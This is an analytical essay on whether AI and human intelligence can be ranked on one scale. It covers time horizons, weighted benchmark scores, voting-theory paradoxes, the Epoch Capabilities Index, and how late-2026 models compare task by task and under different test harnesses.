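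METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, so a single time horizon can't describe both. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

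Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and this doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Long tasks are expensive to time, and as of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it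 from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

Time horizons measure what one agent can do, but a company with enough computers can run thousands. In September 2026, OpenAI did this to solve a famous mathematics problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The run used about 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. A computer-checked version took another 17 hours.

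If every agent ran throughout, the total was 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for a mathematician working 2,000 hours a year. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars. That money could pay a small team of mathematicians for several years, but no amount of money would let one mathematician do 440 years of work by the end of the week.

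The budget was large mainly because many agents ran at once. A single agent running for a hundred years would use the same 880,000 hours, but it could build each step on all the earlier ones. Running agents in parallel helps most when success is easy to recognise, as it is for the SAT portfolios and for proofs that a computer can check. The agents were also attempting every other open Millennium Prize problem, so some of the effort went into problems they didn't solve.

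It is harder to establish how much outside information the agents used. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, with extensive help from AI models, and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI says rumours of two solved Millennium problems inspired its run. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. In the statement Willison quotes, Buckmaster adds that OpenAI said its model did not look up user data, but did not say whether the model had been trained on the drafts the two had put into OpenAI's coding tool. Even a rumour is useful information, because it makes success more likely and so justifies spending millions on an attempt.

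The agents far outperformed any mathematician when measured by elapsed time. For total working time, Ngo's notation suggests that a better comparison is with 10,000 mathematicians working together for 88 hours. A group that size would probably spend much of that time getting organised. It might do better with a year, but then the agents should have a year too.

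## What a single score adds to a partial order, and what it hides

A model's time horizon, like an IQ score or an average over benchmarks (standard tests for AI), reduces results on many tasks to one number. Such a number ranks even pairs of minds in which neither dominates the other, and in a weighted average the weights determine which ranks higher.

### What the weights decide

If a single score rises whenever performance on one task rises and the rest stays the same, it always ranks a dominating mind above the one it dominates. This is because we can turn the lower profile into the higher one by raising entries one at a time, and each change raises the score. Weighted sums with positive weights have this property, and so do products of positive task scores. Ranking minds by their worst results can tie two minds when one dominates the other, but it never reverses their order.

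A score can't give equal values to all incomparable pairs. Birch is incomparable with both Alder and Cedar, but Cedar dominates Alder. If Birch tied with both, Alder and Cedar would tie as well. Any score that preserves dominance must therefore rank Birch above or below at least one of the other two.

The table shows how three sets of weights rank the same three profiles: Alder (6, 3, 3), Birch (1, 1, 10) and Cedar (8, 8, 8).

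| Weights for arithmetic, navigation, translation | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 4.5 | 3.25 | 8 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 3.75 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 3.3 | 8.2 | 8 |

The first two rows repeat the earlier reversal of Alder and Birch. Birch overtakes Cedar only when translation has more than 7/9 (about 78%) of the total weight. So although both pairs are incomparable, the order of Cedar and Birch depends much less on the weights than the order of Alder and Birch does.

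People who disagree about exact weights can still agree on some rankings. If they agree that no task deserves more than half the total weight, Cedar ranks above Birch, while Alder and Birch stay unranked. Any agreed range of weights gives a partial order, in which one mind ranks above another if every weighting in the range puts it ahead. If the range includes all positive weights, this order is dominance, because a mind that is behind on one task falls behind overall when that task gets nearly all the weight. Narrowing the range ranks more pairs, and a single weighting ranks them all, apart from ties.

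The ranking depends on the formula as well as the weights. Suppose one specialist scores 10 on the first task and 0 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a generalist scores 4 on both. Neither specialist dominates the generalist, but no weighted average can put the generalist first, because its average is always 4 and at least one specialist's is always 5 or more. If we multiply the two scores instead, the generalist ranks first with 16, and both specialists get 0.

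Even a plain average has weights, since a subject with twice as many questions counts twice as much. The ADeLe Team recommends ability profiles over such averages, which it says depend on an arbitrary mix of questions. Relying on an average also means assuming that people will use a system under the same conditions as the test, which is unlikely for a general-purpose system.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

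In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general rule for weighting every possible task. Their measure of an agent's intelligence, as Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) write it in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, is

Υ(π) = Σ *w*μ × *V*μ(π),

where π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and *V*μ(π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter set each weight *w*μ to 2^−*K*(μ), where *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that needs 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20. The rule reflects Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust.

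When the task set includes all computable environments, no agent's policy dominates another's, so whenever the measure ranks one agent above another, the order depends on the weights. If one agent did dominate another, the measure would rank it higher, because all these weights are positive.

The weights in turn depend on the programming language, or *reference machine*, as Leike and Hutter show with specially constructed languages. Suppose there were only two environments. One agent earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and another earns 0.3 and 0.8. If the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 5, the first agent scores 0.119 and the second scores 0.063. In a language that reverses the two lengths, the first agent scores 0.053 and the second scores 0.109.

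Hutter describes AIXI's dependence on the reference machine as slight, because changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program's length. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the score, so a difference of 100 bits can change that weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that someone could contrive a machine that makes every environment with an odd-numbered first observation look very complex. An agent that did well only in environments with an even-numbered first observation would then score about as high as one that did well in both kinds.

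### Hutter's order relation

Hutter's original "intelligence order relation" ranks one policy at least as high as another if its expected reward is at least as high after every possible history. The order relation he used for AIXItl instead compares the ratings that programs output for themselves. Both relations resemble dominance and can leave pairs unranked.

However, the expected reward of a policy *p* after a history *h* is already an average over environments:

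*V*(*p*, *h*) = (1/*N*) × Σ 2^−*l*(*q*) × *V*(*p*, *q*, *h*).

The sum runs over every environment program *q* that could have produced the history. *l*(*q*) is the program's length in bits, *V*(*p*, *q*, *h*) is the policy's future reward in that environment, and *N* makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the two environments in the Heaven and Hell example are the only ones, and the program for the one that rewards action 0 is one bit shorter, so that environment gets two-thirds of the weight in the average. Over 100 cycles, a policy that starts with 0 has an expected reward of about 67, and a policy that starts with 1 has about 33. Actions after the first don't affect the reward, so the policies tie after every later history. Hutter's relation therefore ranks the policy that starts with 0 higher, even though each policy does better in one of the two environments. If the other program were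 shorter, the order would reverse.

AIXI ranks highest in this relation because it is defined as the agent that maximises the average that the relation compares, so its rank is not evidence that the relation measures intelligence. Hutter believes that the relation does measure intelligence but has no proof, and notes that a proof would also show that AIXI is universally optimal. Hutter also leaves open how useful the relation is for ranking moderately intelligent agents, which include all the agents anyone can build.

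### Tasks as voters

Another approach, like dominance, uses only the order of the minds on each task. Each task's ranking acts like a ballot. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) show a difficulty with this approach, using an example that starts with nine tasks and three models and then adds a fourth model.

| Number of tasks | Models A, B and C, best to worst | After adding model D |
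|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Many benchmarks rank models by how often they beat another model on a task. By that count, A and B are tied at 10 wins each, and C has 7. When D is added, B leads A by 19 wins to 16, though neither model has changed. B gains more wins because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six.

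We could instead compare models in pairs and see which leads on more tasks. Adding other models can't change a pair's result, but the results may form a cycle. Here A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a voting rule for three or more candidates can meet a few basic conditions only if one voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. The rule must produce a consistent ranking for every possible combination of votes. It must rank one candidate above another whenever all voters do, and its order of any two candidates may depend only on how voters rank those two. If a benchmark's tasks are treated as the voters, the dictator would be a single task.

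Dominance has no dictator and meets all of these conditions except the requirement to rank every pair. Arrow's theorem is therefore a problem only for people who want a complete ranking.

Actual benchmarks have the same weakness as the nine-task example. Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models in HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, and found that the order of those models changed when the other four-fifths were added back. In benchmarks that average scores, replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones can also change the ranking, because it shrinks the gaps between models on that task even though their order on it stays the same. Across 18 benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more irrelevant changes like these could alter the overall ranking. A benchmark can be very stable if all its tasks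 rank the models alike, but any one of those tasks would then give the same ranking.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for cycles and rank reversals in the part of HELM that tests 57 academic subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They found cycles like this in 51 subjects, although they searched many combinations of measures to do so. In world history, they ordered 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth. They found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

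They also showed when majority comparisons give a consistent ranking. One sufficient condition is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the farther they are from it on either side. If the line runs from small models to large ones, speed may rank the smallest highest, accuracy the largest and value for money one in the middle. These rankings differ greatly, but majority comparisons based on them can't form a cycle. The condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues tested.

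A consistent ranking still depends on which measures we choose. In the example with three measures, the middle model beats the other two. If we added two more measures of speed, the smallest model would win.

### Infinitely many voters

Alexander treats environments as voters that rank agents. Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters, but an agent can face infinitely many environments, so Alexander can build a complete ranking of agents in which no single environment is a dictator.

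Call a set of environments *winning* if beating another agent in all of them is enough to rank above it. Alexander's winning sets follow three rules:

1. Any set that contains a winning set is also winning.
2. The environments that two winning sets have in common form a winning set, which can't be empty.
3. For any set, either the set or its complement (all the other environments) is winning.

Mathematicians call such a collection an *ultrafilter*. The third rule ensures that every two agents are ranked or tied. The second rule keeps the ranking consistent. If A beats B throughout one winning set and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C throughout their overlap, which is also a winning set.

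With finitely many environments, these rules always produce a dictator, a single environment that decides every comparison. Suppose there are three. Either environment 1 wins alone or environments 2 and 3 win together. In the second case, either environment 2 wins alone or environments 1 and 3 win together. If 1 and 3 win together, environment 3 wins alone because it is the only one in both winning pairs. Alexander shows that a single environment would be a poor test of intelligence, because an agent that ignores everything and replays a fixed list of actions can match any other agent there.

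With infinitely many environments, there are *free* ultrafilters, in which no single environment determines the ranking. Each one ranks all agents at once, so adding a new agent never changes the order of the others. However, every proof that free ultrafilters exist is non-constructive, and nobody can write one down, so we can't use these "weights" to compare two actual agents.

Tests couldn't help either, because a free ultrafilter has no finite winning sets. By the argument for three environments, any finite winning set would contain an environment that wins alone, which a free ultrafilter doesn't allow. An agent could lose in the first million environments and still rank higher because of its results in the rest.

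The choice of ultrafilter is as open as the choice of weights. If A wins in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, some free ultrafilters rank A higher and others rank B higher. Alexander treats the ultrafilter as a catch-all for hidden choices such as attitude to risk. For example, an agent that stops once it has earned a certain reward avoids later punishments but misses later gains, so whether it beats one that continues depends on how much we dislike risk.

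This ranking can lose information that dominance provides. Suppose A does better than B when the first observation is even and B does better when it is odd. A third agent looks at the first observation and copies whichever of the two is better. It does at least as well as both in every environment and sometimes better than each, so it dominates both. But Alexander proves that an agent of this kind always ties with A or B in the ranking. The environments where it does better than the one it ties with don't form a winning set, so the ranking ignores them.

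Alexander's method also ignores margins of victory, so a lead of 10,000 counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. He defends this by arguing that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a constant gives an equivalent environment. The method is meant for proving results about how intelligence behaves when agents are combined or changed, not as a practical test.

### Fitting one number to many benchmarks

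A score can be useful even if minds can't all be ranked in a single order. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) accepts that true intelligence is probably not a total order, but points out that psychologists still study IQ. Alexander also warns that using numbers adds assumptions. If each agent in an endless series scores at least one point more than the last, the series must eventually overtake any agent with a finite score. Yet we can imagine an agent that forever designs better and better agents, all less intelligent than itself. Alexander's measure allows for such an agent by using ordinals, which continue beyond the counting numbers.

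The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single score that aims to be useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks and estimates a capability *C* for each model, along with a difficulty *D* and a slope α for each benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that make the observed scores likely. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale. The table shows the expected scores on two benchmarks of equal difficulty.

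| Capability index | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

In this formula, a model with a higher index has a higher expected score on every benchmark. The formula therefore implies that, of any two models with different indices, one dominates the other. If each model is better than the other at something, that can appear only as prediction error.

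Those errors are often small. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an earlier version to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. Its capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. FrontierMath alone explained 97%, but only about ten of the models had results on it.

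The remaining errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse at GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a similar pattern using another method, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half of the variation. The second is high for models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The second sum was only borderline significant.

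A single score loses little information when abilities are strongly correlated, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. But comparing models released years apart raises such correlations, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges, because newer models are better at almost everything. A single score can therefore summarise years of progress well but be a poor guide to choosing between two models released in the same month, which are more likely to be incomparable.

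Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a highly specialised model may have a low index even if it is very capable in its own field. A model's index can also shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models, because Epoch fits all the models together. Two models with very close indices could in principle swap ranks, much as adding D broke the tie between A and B.

A single index works less well when people are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, explains that most people score nearly perfectly on some visual and abstract puzzles but close to chance on difficult science questions, while many models show the reverse. No single index can rank people and models correctly on both. A version with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, so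 the researchers had to add assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on all four abilities. Even then, four of their ten runs placed the groups of people somewhat differently.

Equal differences in score also need not be equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the statistical model determines the size of the intervals on Epoch's index, and that a five-point rise in one part of the scale need not match a five-point rise in another, just as a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as one from 85 to 100. When Epoch launched the index, five more points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Steady progress on the index is therefore exponential progress in time horizons, so whether AI capability grows exponentially depends partly on which scale we use.

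### Is a number that predicts well arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single number for general intelligence must be arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and no definitive way to sort them into types or decide how much each type counts. For example, it isn't clear that seeing objects in a cluttered room, which takes complex processing, belongs in the same measure as solving verbal puzzles. A list of tasks that people care about will favour people. A broader list might include detecting electrical fields in water or dodging balls while hovering, and many such lists would be equally defensible.

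Some rankings hold under nearly every formula, even if no formula is uniquely correct. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. They also say a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. How much a score hides is therefore partly an empirical question.

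Predicting results well is a good reason to prefer one formula for a single score over another. Nobody at Epoch chose the benchmarks' difficulties by hand, and the resulting index predicts a good deal. But the best weights depend on what we want to predict. Weights chosen to predict coding would favour Claude models, while weights chosen to predict GeoBench results would favour Gemini. Someone who needs a programmer has good reason to use the coding weights, but that doesn't make them a measure of general intelligence.

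How well a score predicts other abilities also depends on the population. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that an IQ score may indicate broader abilities in a person but need not in a machine. The difficulty of putting people and AI models on one index supports their point.

Oldenburg and colleagues trace this dispute to two conceptions of intelligence. *Realists* hold that it is a single, universal capacity, while *pluralists* hold that it consists of many context-dependent capacities with no common measure. The two groups interpret the same evidence differently.

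| Observation | Realist interpretation | Pluralist interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models improve at many tasks together | Models are approaching one general ability | Developers have optimised for the benchmarks |
| A new ability appears suddenly | Greater size has produced a new kind of reasoning | Pass marks make gradual progress look sudden |
| A model fails at planning or common sense | It needs better engineering or more training | It works in a fundamentally different way from people |

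Realism and pluralism both differ from the view that intelligence is partially ordered. Realism, as Oldenburg and colleagues describe it, doesn't require a linear ranking of all systems, because different systems may be best under different resource limits. Strict pluralism rejects even comparisons by dominance. For example, desert ants find their way home by tracking distance and direction, while animals in other places use landmarks, and a pluralist would say that they are solving different problems. We could compare how reliably each gets home over the same ground, but a pluralist would deny that this measures intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes much.

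To settle this with evidence, we need a case where the two sides expect different results. Epoch suggests one in its post on "Claudiness", which contrasts two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. The contingent world resembles the earlier example of animals with unequal resources, whose competing traits rise together.

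The test is to find an unusual task that developers haven't trained for and see whether models with a higher general score also do better at it. We should expect them to in a deep world, but would have little reason to in a contingent world. Outsiders would find this test hard to carry out because they don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the sample.

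Epoch treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, benchmark scores rise together only while developers keep investing in every ability, so a single score would become less informative if they began to specialise.

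## Current AI systems compared with people and with one another

We have to compare results task by task to find out whether an AI system dominates a person, a rival or its own predecessor, because a general score can hide tasks on which the system does worse.

### Profiles in place of totals

In ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues' method, a model's level on each ability scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. This level doesn't show how reliable the model is on easy tasks, so of two models at the same level, one could get 99% of much easier tasks right and the other 90%.

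The table breaks down the scores of GPT-4 (27%) and GPT-5 (57%) in *A Definition of AGI*, which gives up to ten points in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
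| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and ties with it in the other three, so it dominates GPT-4 on this list. But each domain's score is capped at ten points, the level set by a well-educated adult, so the profile can show that a model falls short of that adult or matches them, but not that it dominates them.

Google DeepMind's framework has no such cap, because it records the percentage of adults a system outperforms on each of its ten faculties. But it raises the question of who counts as a typical adult. The obvious choice is someone at the median on every faculty. A system just above the median on all ten would dominate that profile, but among real people it would dominate only those below the median on all ten. That is one adult in 1,024 if the faculties are independent, and one in 11 if they correlate at 0.5, as in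 the earlier model with a general part and special parts. Saying that a system dominates the median profile is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that it dominates most adults.

### Questions that people find easy

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

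On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and related versions of a question, they passed an average of 85.8% of the question groups. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best result, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All five scored 100% on the measure that gives a model several chances and counts its successes, so they can answer these questions but don't do so every time.

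How these models compare with a person therefore depends on how we score them. They have reached the ceiling if we count the best of several tries, so nobody can beat them on that measure, but a careful person might do better if we count only consistent success. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can do, which doesn't tell us how often one person would get a whole group right. People also make mistakes, and someone who answers 97% of such questions correctly, with independent errors, would get four in a row right only 89% of the time.

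The exam is also designed to find weaknesses. A question could seed a group only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results can show that exceptions to AI superiority exist, but they overstate how common those exceptions are among easy questions in general.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and letting the models think for longer helped far less with images than with text. Some visual errors also recur on every attempt. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a photograph of library shelves and asks whether two more white books would fit. The existing gaps are large enough, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. All three models were also wrong every time about whether the chains on a horse-drawn plough were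 taut. Elorian picked these examples to illustrate failures, and newer models have come out since, but repeated identical errors are better evidence of a missing ability than occasional ones.

### Unfamiliar games and paid work

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests whether a player can work out an unfamiliar game. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, guess what counts as winning and plan a sequence of moves. The score depends on how efficiently the player acts compared with human players. People could solve every game, though no one person necessarily solved them all. In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1%.

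Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels, according to an announcement quoted in Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. If each level counts as a task, the model nearly dominates humans, with exceptions on 4% of the tasks. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, found the result impressive but expected the model to have many more problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

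The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a set of 240 paid freelance projects from 23 fields, covers some of those tasks. In October 2025, the best agents completed less than 3% of the projects acceptably. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this gain alone as proof that the model could handle work previously impossible for AI.

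Fable 5.2 fails at most of these projects, but the index gives little reason to think that a typical adult would do better. The standard is the work of a professional in each field, and few people could do professional work in even two or three of the 23. The index therefore compares AI with something closer to the human envelope than to any one person. A model could fail more than half the projects and still dominate most individuals across the full set.

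The evidence is against any current system dominating a typical adult, mainly because people are better at everyday vision. A typical adult doesn't dominate the leading models either, since the models know far more and are much better at mathematics. The two are therefore incomparable on any broad list of tasks. If the list leaves out vision, physical work and dealing with people, the models come much closer to dominating. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses roughly that kind of list, defining AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there because it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. Mollick added that simple errors were no longer the main cause, which made the remaining gaps harder to describe.

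### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the two strongest public models in late November 2026, and testers disagreed about which was better. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable first overall and in tests of physics reasoning, factual knowledge and difficult expert questions. Astra led on scientific research tasks, building interactive 3D scenes and a trial version of a robotics test.

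Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found the opposite overall order in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields in which they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. Epoch AI got a different result again when it tested the models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard for an employee, but Fable came much closer. The table shows the results for which both models have a score.

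| Test | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's staff work, share of requirements met | 82% | 65% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 79% | 70.3% |
| GDPx | 16.4% | 19.3% |
| Robotics | 75 | 79 |
| Interactive 3D scenes, rated by people | 1271 | 1318 |

Fable and Astra are incomparable if each has at least one real lead over the other, but some of their measured leads are small enough to be chance. On GDPx, Astra leads by 2.9 percentage points, or about six of 206 tasks. If each task is scored pass or fail, the typical error in the difference between two such scores is about 3.8 points. The 3D ratings look like Elo ratings. If they are, Astra's 47-point lead means that people would prefer its scene to Fable's about 57% of the time.

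The tests for which only the models' order is available are also short. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses 70 scientific research tasks and 40 physics questions. If two models each succeed about half the time, the difference between their scores on one run of each test would typically be off by 8 points for the research tasks and 11 for the physics questions. The error is somewhat smaller in practice, because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail the hard ones.

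Fable's 17-point lead on Epoch's work is the largest gap in the table, though it comes from only about a dozen long tasks. Each of Astra's leads is less certain. They could all be due to chance if Fable were actually level or barely ahead on each of those tests, but they come from different testers and kinds of task, so it is more likely that Astra really is better at something.

The previous pair of models had a similar split. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the math part of Epoch's index, while Fable 5.1 led the software part by 167 to 164. Kan and colleagues also describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, though it tops their overall ranking.

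### How much the set-up matters

A model takes a test through a *harness*, the software that gives it the task, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness can affect the score more than the choice of model does. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one supplied by OpenAI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from the 70.3% in the table to 100% with a similar harness.

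The main difference between the two harnesses is memory. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

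The choice of harness affects which model leads. Fable is ahead by about nine points when both models use the standard harness. Astra with its adapter beats Fable without one by 21 points, but the extra memory gives Astra a larger budget. We could fairly give both models the same harness to compare the models themselves, or give each the harness that suits it best to show buyers what it can do in use. Fable's standard score isn't enough for the second comparison, because another harness might suit it better.

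The harness also complicates the comparison with people, because a model that loses most of its reasoning between moves has a handicap that no human player has. On that view, the higher score is fairer for comparing models with people, even though the lower one is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI use safety filters that block some requests about biology and computer security. Kan and colleagues say these filters lower the scores of Fable and Astra, so they also publish a ranking that leaves out biology, security and alignment research. They think either ranking is defensible, because a refusal doesn't help the customer but doesn't show that the model lacks the ability either. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, probably because its rivals refused more often.

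Some systems pass a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the original Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index to the older Opus 4.8. Evaluators had to choose between testing Fable alone and testing the combination customers would use. If one system outperforms another except in fields where requests to it are blocked, the exception may therefore reflect the company's policy or the older model more than the mind being tested.

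### New versions and their predecessors

Developers normally release a new version of a model because it is better overall, but it can be worse at some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on Artificial Analysis' general index, but three points lower on the same company's index of coding agents. Most of the loss came from a 14-point drop on one test. Artificial Analysis found that the new model more often left key facts out of its answers.

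This looks like a real loss, though the size of the drop alone would be weak evidence. On a pass-or-fail test with 100 questions, 14 points would be about twice the typical error in the difference, and anyone who compares two versions on a dozen tests will often find a drop that large by chance. But random variation wouldn't make the answers worse in one particular way, so GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol are probably incomparable.

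The larger GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the general index and the same on the coding index. The unchanged coding score is compatible with dominance, but gains on some coding tests could also have offset losses on others. The September upgrade was also uneven. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index and led by two points on the coding index, while using about a third as many tokens for the coding tasks.

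A bigger model can also lose to a smaller one from the same company. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the newer and more expensive Fable 5.2 on two tests of office work, in which a judge rates the finished product. He also preferred Opus for editing. Judges' ratings partly reflect taste, so Fable may have lost more because of its style than its ability, but a customer who wants a well-edited document has reason to care about both.

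Other apparent losses come from changes in the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index in September and 57 in late October. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis replaced some of the index's tests and made others harder. Comparing an old model's September score with a new model's November score could make an improvement look like a decline.

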